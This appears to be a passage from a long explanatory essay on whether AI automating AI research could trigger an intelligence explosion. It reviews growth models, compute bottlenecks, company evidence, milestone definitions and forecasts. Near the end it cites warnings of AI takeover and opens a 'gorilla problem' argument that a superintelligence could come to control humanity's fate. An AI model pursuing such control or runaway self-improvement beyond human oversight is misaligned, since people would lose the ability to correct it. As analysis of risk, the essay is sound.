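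Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, gave an early example in 1985. If AI took over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling in speed took two years, the second would take the faster researchers one year and the third six months. If this pattern continued, computer speed would become infinite after four years. The argument fails if some part of making a faster chip takes a minimum amount of time, however fast the researchers are.

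Ord thinks such minimums are very likely. The loops in AI research differ greatly in length. An AI system can rewrite the software around itself in seconds, a better method of initial training takes months to produce a benefit, and a successor to the current machines for printing chips could take decades to develop. The quickest loops affect only a small part of what makes a system capable, so they would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed.

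Suppose that each generation doubles efficiency, the first takes six months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the last. With no minimum time per generation, efficiency would approach infinity at five years. If no generation can take less than a month, the acceleration ends after about four and a quarter years. Efficiency then doubles every month, growing about 4,000-fold a year, until it approaches some other limit.

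Ord thinks it quite plausible that progress will begin at the pace of human research, speed up as AI takes over more of the research, continue for a time at a much faster exponential rate, and finally level off. The laws of physics might set the ceiling, but an intelligence explosion could also end well short of the best possible intelligence because of the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or training data, or some weakness in the AI system that started it.

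Ord stresses that none of this makes the process slow enough to be safe. Even if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, people would still face a decade of progress every year.

### Estimates of whether growth would accelerate

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson tried to establish whether AI research can speed itself up in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They used the ratio *λ*/*β* instead of the difference between *λ* and *β*. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles, and growth accelerates if it is above 1.

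Much of their evidence came from Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho, who compared the growth of research effort in several kinds of software with the improvements it produced. The ratio of improvement to effort was roughly 1.4 for computer vision and 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish. Such estimates need adjusting in both directions. Counting only efficiency leaves out the work that made systems more capable, which makes research look less productive than it was. But researchers also had more computing power for experiments every year, so not all of the improvement came from their labour.

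In later work Davidson settled on a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for the ratio of *λ* to *β*, with a middle value of 1.2. The ratio is also 1.2 in the first worked case above, where *λ* is 0.6 and *β* is 0.5, and it is 0.75 in the second. Both are well inside the range, so the historical evidence doesn't settle whether the loop would speed up or fade.

Progress could be fast at first even if it later slows. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, consider two more quantities: how much faster research becomes at the moment AI can do all of it, and how far software is from its ultimate limits. Suppose that software efficiency had been doubling every eight months and that full automation immediately made research eight times faster. The first doubling would then take one month. In the fading case, where each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as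 the last, ten doublings would still take only about 20 months instead of 80.

Davidson and Houlden give a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These probabilities rest on their judgement about three uncertain quantities, and they apply only once AI can do all the work of AI research.

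More data may not settle the question in advance. Ord shows that whether a curve eventually becomes vertical depends on its entire future course, so no measurement over a limited period can prove that it will or rule it out. Near the borderline, small errors in *λ* and *β* also reverse the forecast, and both have been measured only roughly.

### Whether scarce computing power blocks the loop

The model assumes that AI researchers need computing power only to think, but they also need it for experiments. A researcher with an idea for a better training method has to train an AI system with it to see whether it works. If companies had a million times as many researchers but no more chips, most of the additional researchers might spend their time waiting to run experiments.

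Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tested whether AI companies can substitute researchers for computing power in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' salaries in those years. If a company can easily use one in place of the other, it should respond by shifting its spending heavily towards chips. The elasticity of substitution measures how strong this response is. If it is above 1, enough extra labour can make up for a lack of chips, but if it is below 1, the lack of chips eventually limits progress no matter how many researchers there are.

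Their first estimate was about 2.6, which would mean that a shortage of chips wouldn't stop AI research from speeding itself up. For the second, they measured computing power by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the best current models. This estimate was about zero. If that is right, research needs labour and experiments in fixed proportions, and extra labour alone adds nothing.

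The two estimates differ because training runs grew as chips got cheaper. A given calculation cost much less in 2024 than in 2014, but an experiment large enough to be informative about the best models didn't. The better estimate therefore depends on how large an experiment has to be. The first is closer if researchers can learn what they need from small models, and the second is closer if many ideas work on small models but fail on large ones. Data from four companies over ten years aren't enough to tell which is closer.

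Davidson has argued that AI researchers could get around much of the shortage by designing better experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and testing ideas on smaller models. More efficient software would also let the same chips run more experiments of a given quality. But the quality researchers need may rise too. If they use every gain in efficiency to build a more capable model with the same amount of computing, a test on the newest model will take as much computing as before.

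Scarce computing power would also affect the starting point. Tadepalli's ceilings arise when the last few tasks that machines can't do hold back the rest. They apply to any input that doesn't grow with the number of AI researchers, and experiments are the most obvious candidate.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that the loop is very unlikely to run long enough to produce superintelligence. He disputes the claim that machine intelligence would grow at an accelerating rate until it was far beyond the human level. He thinks such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence and that its defenders have offered little.

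Part of his case is that good ideas become harder to find, and his main example is computer chips. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that it took more than 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the density of chips as it had in the early 1970s.

Over roughly four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers doubled just over four times. In the model, this puts *λ*/*β* at about 5, well above the threshold of 1. Ideas did get harder to find, but each doubling of the number of researchers was enough to sustain progress through about five doublings of chip density. If better chips had supplied the researchers, as better AI might, progress would have accelerated. Chip research therefore supports Thorstad's premise that ideas get harder to find, but not his conclusion. Stockfish, with a ratio below 1, is a better example for him.

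Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance. Chess programs are again a standard example, because their Elo ratings have risen steadily. Ord's discussion of measurement provides an answer. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so the same programs improved linearly in Elo points and exponentially in their odds of beating a fixed opponent, and neither scale is the true measure of progress.

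This reply shows only that the shape of such a curve is weak evidence about intelligence, which removes the objection but doesn't prove the opposite. It would be more useful to know how much faster a more capable system does research, but few people have measured that.

Two further objections are that any process can stall at its slowest step and that chips can't keep shrinking once their parts are a few atoms wide. Both are sound, and the first is the issue that Whitfill and Wu failed to settle. The second applies less to software, which can improve without better chips, although software must have limits too. Davidson and Houlden guess that efficiency could improve by a factor of between a million and ten quadrillion after full automation, but a range that wide mainly reflects how little is known.

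Thorstad's strongest point is that the philosophical arguments prove little. Chalmers defended his thesis that design ability rises in proportion to intelligence partly by arguing that Turing's lead over an average person was much larger in computer design than in general intelligence. Thorstad answers that a comparison between two people covers only a tiny part of the range of intelligence, so it can't show that the same relationship holds for a system a thousand times more capable.

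Defenders of the loop can accept this and still expect dramatic progress for a few years. Ten doublings of efficiency would increase AI labour a thousandfold, and the relationship would need to hold only over that range. But Thorstad's argument does undermine confidence that the process would continue as far as Chalmers's "AI++".

### Evidence from inside the companies

Until recently, sceptics could say that no AI system had ever shown sustained self-improvement. El Louadi made this argument in *Humanity in the Age of AI* in November 2025. He wrote that experiments had produced modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off, and that people had made every important advance in AI design since 2023. He also argued that returns on spending were falling, because companies' annual research and development spending had risen from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while yearly gains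 on the MMLU test had fallen from 16.1 points to 3.6. That comparison is weak, because MMLU scores cannot exceed 100% and the best models were already close.

By 2026, AI was doing some of the work of AI research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on an expert workshop, described AI systems as an increasingly integral part of research at the leading companies. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026).

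AI can write most of the code without leading the research, so Anthropic also estimates how much of its research and development AI does with only high-level human supervision. That share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the figure needs independent confirmation.

If AI did this 26% instantly and people did everything else at their old speed, research would go 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. AI also helps with the remaining work, so the real gain could be larger, but to double the pace it would have to save half of all research time. Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration in its progress.

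In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI cautioned that overall progress probably wouldn't rise as fast as its measures of activity, because AI research has many possible bottlenecks. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) lists computing power among them and notes that AI agents, models that work through a task on their own, rarely did high-level planning.

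OpenAI's second report of the same name (2026) followed on 18 November. The next table combines figures from TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* and Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026):

| | Earlier in 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
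| Success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% (March) | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% (March) | 35% |
| Eight-hour agent workdays per researcher per day | about 0.5 (May) | 5.7 |
| Median daily spending on agents per researcher, at list prices | $1,500 (September) | $2,400 |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Without help, agents succeeded at monitoring a training run 79% of the time, launching one 35% of the time, and writing software for running models 25% of the time. Researchers also complained that seemingly finished work could contain mistakes that took a lot of human effort to fix.

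The success rates allow a rough comparison with METR's tests. If we treat the two groups of tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, METR's formula gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October. The October figure is less than half of METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025. The 80% horizon rises much less, from about 13 minutes to 16, although calculating it requires extending the curve to tasks much shorter than those OpenAI reported.

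The writer Ramez Naam reaches a similar conclusion in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly between June and October than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict, and that the gap is widening. He attributes the gap to the tests, whose automatically scored tasks are tidier than real research.

His evidence is a good reason to distrust forecasts that infer research progress directly from METR's chart. It is a less reliable measure of how fast the agents themselves improve because, as OpenAI warns, researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices change over time. If they delegate harder or vaguer tasks as they come to trust the agents, the success rate can stay flat while the agents get better. The success rate could also overstate improvement if researchers learn to avoid delegating tasks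 that agents usually fail.

A more direct test is whether models are improving faster. OpenAI keeps its own version of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year on this version since August 2025. Epoch estimates that the leading models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's rate is about 17% faster, but the two versions of the index may not be strictly comparable.

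If an agent workday were worth as much as a human one, OpenAI's research labour would have grown to 6.7 times its human level by October. With *λ* at 0.6, progress should then have been about three times faster. The index shows no such speed-up, but the full effect couldn't have appeared yet, because most of the growth in agent use came after May and models released by November drew heavily on earlier work.

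OpenAI also asked 101 of its research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. If the remaining 60% of a team with agents can do as much as the whole team without them, agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. With *λ* at 0.6, this would speed up research by about 36%. The answers are guesses about a hypothetical choice, but they are consistent with a speedup well below twofold. They also suggest that researchers would miss a given share of their computing power more than the same share of their team, which supports the view that experiments are a serious constraint.

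Ideas still come mostly from people. According to Infobae, the researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited people with every central idea. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights, and another said his own idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later stages of training and on safety monitoring still credited people with every idea they named. El Louadi's claim about where advances come from has held up quite well, but the first exceptions appeared within a year. One OpenAI researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

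A loop is self-sustaining when each round of improvement adds enough research effort to produce the next, without companies adding more people or chips. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI research has not reached that point, and the companies' own figures support this. AI is making AI research faster, but probably well under twice as fast. Most of the progress still comes from people and growing supplies of chips.

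### The warning of September 2026

Some of the people closest to this work expect the situation to change soon. Twenty-two researchers published *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Chan, Winter, Barto and colleagues, 2026) on 28 September 2026 through a University of Cambridge programme on AI policy. They include the neural network pioneers Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. All wrote in a personal capacity.

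Chan and colleagues argue that once AI reaches expert level, one leading company could run the equivalent of millions of researchers on the computing power it has now, and that this workforce could grow as it built better successors. They think this could outweigh both the growing difficulty of finding ideas and the tasks that are hard to automate, and set off an intelligence explosion.

The paper's most striking figure is a tenfold acceleration, which would fit a year of progress at today's pace into about five weeks. News reports gave different impressions of when this might happen. Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) described progress becoming ten times faster in about a year and a half if nothing got in the way. Qubit's *Kezelhetetlen intelligenciarobbanásra figyelmeztetnek a világ vezető AI-kutatói* (2026) explained that the year and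 a half begins once AI research is fully automated, and that the figure comes from only some of the models. No company had fully automated AI research by November 2026.

The paper is more cautious than much of the coverage. It describes its evidence as preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect, as Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo* notes. It doesn't claim that an explosion has begun, although it says the newest systems are probably getting close to the turning point. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) summarises the paper's view as "far from certain" and lists the obstacles the paper discusses: shortages of computing power, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs.

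Several of the authors know more than outsiders about what AI does inside their companies, which gives their judgement some weight. Those companies also benefit when investors believe their systems will soon do the work of millions of researchers. Hinton and Bengio have less of an obvious reason to exaggerate, but they see less of the internal evidence.

Long training runs make the tenfold speedup harder to reach. A large run takes three months or more, according to Exame. At ten times today's pace, three months would have to bring as much progress as two and a half years do now. Each new model would have to improve on the last by much more than models do now, or developers would have to make the runs much shorter or find most of their improvements without large runs.

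## Thresholds for a reversal and forecasts of when they will be crossed

A tenfold acceleration is one of many turning points that researchers and companies have proposed between today's AI and superintelligence. Some are defined by how capable a machine is, and others by the share of thinking that machines do. Forecasters often give a date without saying which turning point they mean.

### Bostrom's landmarks

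Bostrom's 2014 book defines three thresholds for an improving AI system. The system reaches the *human baseline* when its general intellectual ability matches that of a representative adult with ordinary tools and sources of information. It reaches the *crossover* when its own work drives most of its further improvement. It reaches the *civilisation baseline* when it matches the combined intellectual ability of humanity.

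The human baseline is a threshold for the balance of ability, while the civilisation baseline is a threshold for the balance of total thinking because it includes everything people achieve together. The crossover also concerns total thinking, but only in AI design.

A system with uneven abilities has no clear moment of passing the human baseline. Improving AI requires only some of an ordinary adult's skills, so a system could pass the crossover before it reaches that baseline.

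### Milestones in automating AI research

Most newer thresholds concern AI research alone. The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, uses a series of stages defined by ability. The first is the *automated coder*, an AI that can do all the coding at a leading AI company. The next is an AI that can do all of AI research, including deciding what to try. The group expects an AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks to come later, followed by superintelligence.

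OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 has a "Critical" level for AI self-improvement, which means fully automated AI research. AI would reach this level if an agent outperformed human research scientists, or if a full generation of improvement took a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (four weeks instead of 20, for example) and that pace held for several months. The second condition would therefore take months to confirm.

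The success rates OpenAI reported for its agents suggest that the agents had reached neither the automated coder nor the Critical level by October 2026.

### Whether AI has doubled the pace at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks, has a threshold that is easier to reach. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The company will also consider the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, and automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase.

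In the second case, progress has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and also twice the fastest rate it sustained without such help over at least three generations of models. The trend must also seem likely to bring further acceleration. Anthropic reworded the definition in April after readers pointed out that it was unclear.

Doubling the growth rate of effective compute can also require more than doubling the pace of algorithmic progress. Suppose that computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, so that effective compute grows 9-fold. Anthropic explains that at double the rate, it would grow 81-fold. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one.

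METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration, most of which it attributed to AI. People still controlled the research and used AI mainly as an assistant.

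Five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic declared the threshold met. It based the decision on expectations for future models and the overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models, according to its stock-market filing of 10 November, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

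Anthropic has therefore met its threshold by the policy's own wording, but an observed doubling is less certain because METR's interval extends well below 2. METR calculated that figures in an unpublished version of Anthropic's August risk report implied a factor of 1.97. Yet Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by mid-July. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks that Anthropic has since crossed it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

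Outsiders can't check the most important evidence or repeat METR's analysis of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that explaining the speed-up in detail could help others go faster, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's judgement deserves more weight than Anthropic's alone, because METR has been willing to criticise the company. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from automated research.

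If METR is right, AI contributes more to research at Anthropic than OpenAI's figures suggested it does at OpenAI. Anthropic's unreleased models may help more, but the measurements also differ. OpenAI's staff guessed what their agents were worth to them, whereas METR measured a trend in test scores.

METR's estimate also shows why the crossover is hard to test. If AI caused the whole acceleration, removing it would cut the rate of progress from 1.9 to 1, a loss of 47%. Removing the people would presumably stop most of the work, so this test would credit AI with almost half of the progress and people with nearly all of it. The shares add up to more than 100% because some of the progress depends on both. Progress that continued while people did little of the research would be a clearer sign of the crossover, and METR expects fully autonomous contributions to play a larger role soon.

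Parity in research effort is much further away, because it compares machines with human researchers in every field. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic employees said, in informal polls and interviews, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If this were true of 20,000 AI researchers worldwide, AI would add the equivalent of 220,000 researchers, about 2% of the world's 10 million. Machines could therefore do most of the work in AI research and still contribute little to research as a whole.

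| Turning point | Definition | Test | Balance | Met by late November 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline (Bostrom) | matches a representative adult's general intellectual ability | no agreed test | ability | on many tasks, but not shown across the board |
| Doubled pace (Anthropic) | AI progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly owing much to automation | trend in combined test scores, observed or expected | none directly, though it is evidence about AI research | yes, on expected progress |
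| Full substitution (Anthropic) | models could replace all its research scientists and engineers | comparison with staff at a cost within a factor of five | ability in AI research | no |
| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | does all the coding at a leading AI company | whether the company could manage without human coders | ability in coding | no |
| "Critical" self-improvement (OpenAI) | fully automated AI research | a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months | ability in AI research | no sign of it in OpenAI's figures |
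| Crossover (Bostrom) | the system's own work drives most of its improvement | no agreed test | total thinking in AI research | probably not |
| Parity (MacAskill and Moorhouse) | AI research effort equals that of all human researchers | AI work converted into an equivalent number of people | total thinking in research | no |
| Civilisation baseline (Bostrom) | matches humanity's combined intellectual ability | no agreed test | total thinking | no |

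None of these thresholds is about control, although companies adopted theirs partly because they feared losing control. A system could cross them all while people still made the decisions, unless greater ability itself gives machines control.

### Paths between the thresholds

Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. Most people who now warn of a fast takeoff expect it to take months, which Bostrom would call moderate. In his slow case, governments would have time to create and test new institutions, while in his fast case people would have to rely on whatever they had prepared beforehand.

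Progress could plateau before or after AI automates AI research. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, put the chance of a long plateau at 10–20% in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. One early sign would be test scores rising more slowly even as companies spent more on training. Another would be agents failing at the same kinds of research task from one model to the next. A stall in released models alone would be weak evidence, since a company might be keeping its best models for itself.

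AI could become a little more useful to researchers each year, with no sudden jump. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, says Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who then worked for the US government, expected this. He thought runaway self-improvement was possible but a slow ramp-up was more likely, which would give people a chance to intervene. Observers would see research speed up over several years while people still did the tasks that limited its pace. They would also have time to see large effects in other industries. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suggest two signs that should make planners reconsider any long timeline: AI that independently completes software projects lasting several weeks, and the substantial automation of more than half of AI research.

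In a fast takeoff, each doubling of the pace of progress would take less time than the last, new generations of models would arrive closer together, and the models companies used internally would move further ahead of those they sold. METR found that Anthropic had finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. The time between those models isn't necessarily the time between generations, because training runs can overlap and one model may not have helped build the next.

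People outside the companies might be late to recognise a fast takeoff. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone are compatible with an unchanged trend apart from one jump, at Mythos. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Insiders can be late too. According to Zinner, Anthropic admits in its filing that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it happened.

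A doubled pace is consistent with the early part of either a gradual rise or a fast takeoff. To tell them apart, observers would need to know how quickly the next doubling came and whether AI or additional chips and staff caused it.

### Current forecasts

The largest survey of AI researchers, run by AI Impacts in late 2023, had 2,778 respondents. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. The survey also described an argument that, if AI did most research and development, the resulting feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that 53% of respondents gave this at least an even chance.

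In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts and a group of superforecasters, and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute counts AI as AGI only if it does better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that it did arrive by then, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters. Someone with exactly the experts' median answers would therefore give AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, half of the 80%.

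Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from its users, sets lower thresholds. For "weakly general AI", a single system has to pass a text-based Turing test, do well on a language-understanding test and a school maths exam, and learn an old video game. In July 2026, the median forecast from about 1,800 users was August 2028. The threshold for the "first general AI system" includes passing a harder Turing test and assembling a model car, and the median forecast from about 1,900 users was October 2032.

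The gap between two median forecasts can differ from the time people expect to pass between the two events. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, made this point to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in August. His median forecast was around 2030 or 2031 for full automation of AI research, and around 2033 for AI that beats all humans at any job it takes on, but he thought the second would probably follow within a year of the first.

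Both can be true if, for example, automation is equally likely to arrive in 2028, 2030, 2031, 2035 or 2040, and the second milestone follows two years later in the 2031 case and one year later in the others. The median dates are then 2031 and 2033, two years apart, although the median wait is one year. Metaculus avoids this problem with a separate question about how many months will pass between weak AGI and superintelligence.

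Several individual forecasts from autumn 2026 give much earlier dates. In October, Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, said superintelligence could be a year to 18 months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. After METR's report, Cotra wrote that simply extrapolating the acceleration implied superintelligence within a year, if each gain in speed helped produce the next. On 19 November, *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as 2027.

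Christiano's revision is especially notable because he had previously thought a slow ramp-up more likely. He joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September. In an interview released on 16 November, he gave about a one-third chance of superintelligence within a year if development continued at its current pace, according to HeadTopics' *「1年以内に超知能誕生の確率は3分の1」 OpenAI財団理事が開発の一時停止を提言*. By superintelligence he meant AI far beyond human ability and powerful enough to overthrow a government. He cited METR's estimate of 1.9 and the hundreds of mathematical results that AI had produced in about a month. He thought superintelligence could be only months away once AI was improving AI.

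Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) reports that a week earlier, Christiano had also told an audience in Toronto that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. This forecast concerns control as well as ability. Hinton, who had been warning that AI might surpass people within ten years, called Christiano's shorter timeline "terrifying".

| Forecaster and date | What has to happen | Forecast |
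|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, April–May 2026 | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | median 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | weakly general AI | median August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | first general AI system | median October 2032 |
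| AI Futures Project model, December 2025 | superintelligence | 2034 |
| Greenblatt, August 2026 | AI beats all humans at any job | median about 2033 |
| Turner, October 2026 | superintelligence | possibly late 2027 to spring 2028 |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI far beyond human ability and able to overthrow a government | about a one-third chance within a year |

The November forecasts are not independent, because Christiano and Cotra both relied on METR's report and Hinton was reacting to Christiano. If the redacted evidence turned out to be misleading, all three would have reason to reconsider. The surveys are limited by predating recent evidence. AI Impacts surveyed researchers three years before the November forecasts, and the 2026 panel answered before the autumn's results in mathematics and METR's findings at Anthropic.

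### Definitions and beliefs about feedback

Part of the spread comes from wording alone. AI Impacts asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others when every *occupation* would be fully automatable. The forecast was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Sarma and colleagues, in a text largely drafted by language models and checked by people, say the occupation milestone also requires economic deployment. But AI Impacts told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption. Occupations consist of tasks, so a 69-year gap is hard to explain by any real difference between the two events. Sarma and colleagues add that asking about the same definition in different ways can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

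Deployment matters in other forecasts. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten debated one that gave a 25% chance that AI would be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, but only a 50% chance that it would be doing half of all knowledge-work jobs within ten years after that. A reader could take the first estimate to mean that upheaval is imminent and find the second reassuring.

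Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement among forecasts. The AI Futures Project's model of December 2025 put superintelligence in 2034, while Turner thinks it could come six or seven years sooner. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, who work in the same organisations and look at the same data, often disagree greatly about timelines. Much of this disagreement is about how far each improvement in AI will speed up the next.

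Suppose that AI has just doubled the pace of progress. The table shows how long it would take to cover a distance that would have required 10 or 40 years at the old pace:

| What happens to the pace next | A goal 10 years away at the old pace | A goal 40 years away at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| It returns to normal after a year | 9 years | 39 years |
| It stays doubled | 5 years | 20 years |
| It doubles again every year | 2.5 years | 4.3 years |
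| It doubles after every two old years' worth of progress | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

Raising the threshold from 10 to 40 years delays the date it is crossed by 15 years or more if there is no further acceleration, but makes little difference if feedback is strong. So someone who expects strong feedback can give nearly the same date for AGI and superintelligence, as Greenblatt does for his two milestones, while someone who expects weak feedback needs to know exactly which threshold a question refers to.

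The last row can't be taken literally, because in the 40-year case the final step would last about a minute, while a large training run takes months. But the row does show why people who expect anything close to it pay little attention to precise definitions.

Cotra gives a reason to take feedback seriously. She estimates that if AI has doubled overall progress without faster growth in computing power, it must have made algorithms improve two to three times as fast. She assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, so research labour must rise by the square of this, or 4 to 9 times. Good ideas also run out sooner at the higher speed, which raises her estimate to roughly 10 times. This is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff report, but the match is weak support. Her figure is very uncertain, and METR criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May,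 partly because people find it hard to judge such effects accurately.

Cotra's reasoning also implies that progress will slow again if AI can't supply enough extra labour to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas, as in the table's first row. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks large enough to stop further progress, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. The disagreement over feedback therefore depends largely on evidence that most forecasters haven't seen.

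### How earlier forecasts fared

Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, but none did. In 1998, Bostrom made a case that superintelligence would arrive within the first third of the twenty-first. That period ends in seven years, and his forecast no longer looks unusually early.

More recent forecasts have often been too cautious about specific achievements. Tao's speculation that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann Hypothesis might come in 2050 was off by 24 years. Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, which is below METR's interval. The Forecasting Research Institute has concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

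Survey forecasts have moved in the same direction. Between 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts' median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, and its median for the automation of every occupation moved 48 years earlier. Shifts this large in one year suggest that respondents' earlier dates were never very firm, but they don't prove that the new dates are better.

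AI 2027 is harder to grade. When the AI Futures Project published it in April 2025, it treated 2027 as the most likely year for AI to automate coding and take over its own development. A forecaster's most likely year can be well before their median if they also think much later dates are possible. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo said events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario, and his own forecast was around 2030, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The group's revised model put autonomous coding in the 2030s.

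A year later, Mowshowitz said the acceleration METR found at Anthropic was several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, while Naam found OpenAI's agents far behind it on real research tasks. They can both be right, because Mowshowitz compares the pace at which models improve and Naam compares the length of work they can do reliably.

Forecasters can learn from their errors about test scores and proofs because those forecasts resolve within months or years. Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no comparable record of resolved forecasts about AGI. Someone who underestimated progress in mathematics may still expect AI to be able to run a company sooner than it actually will.

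## Whether greater intelligence would bring control

Turing expected that machines able to outthink people would take control, but he gave little argument for this. Today, people usually argue for it by comparing humans with other animals. A gorilla is far stronger than a person, yet gorillas' survival depends mostly on what people decide about forests, hunting and conservation. Bostrom suggested in his 2014 book that humanity's future could come to depend on a superintelligence in the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this the "gorilla problem" in *Human Compatible* (2019).

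### The argument from human dominance

The argument has four premises:

1. People largely determine what happens to gorillas, and gorillas have almost no say in what happens to people.
2. People have this power because they are more intelligent.
3. A similar gap in intelligence would have a similar effect between machines and people.
4. A superintelligence would be far more intelligent than people.

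If all four are true, a superintelligence would largely determine what happens to people.

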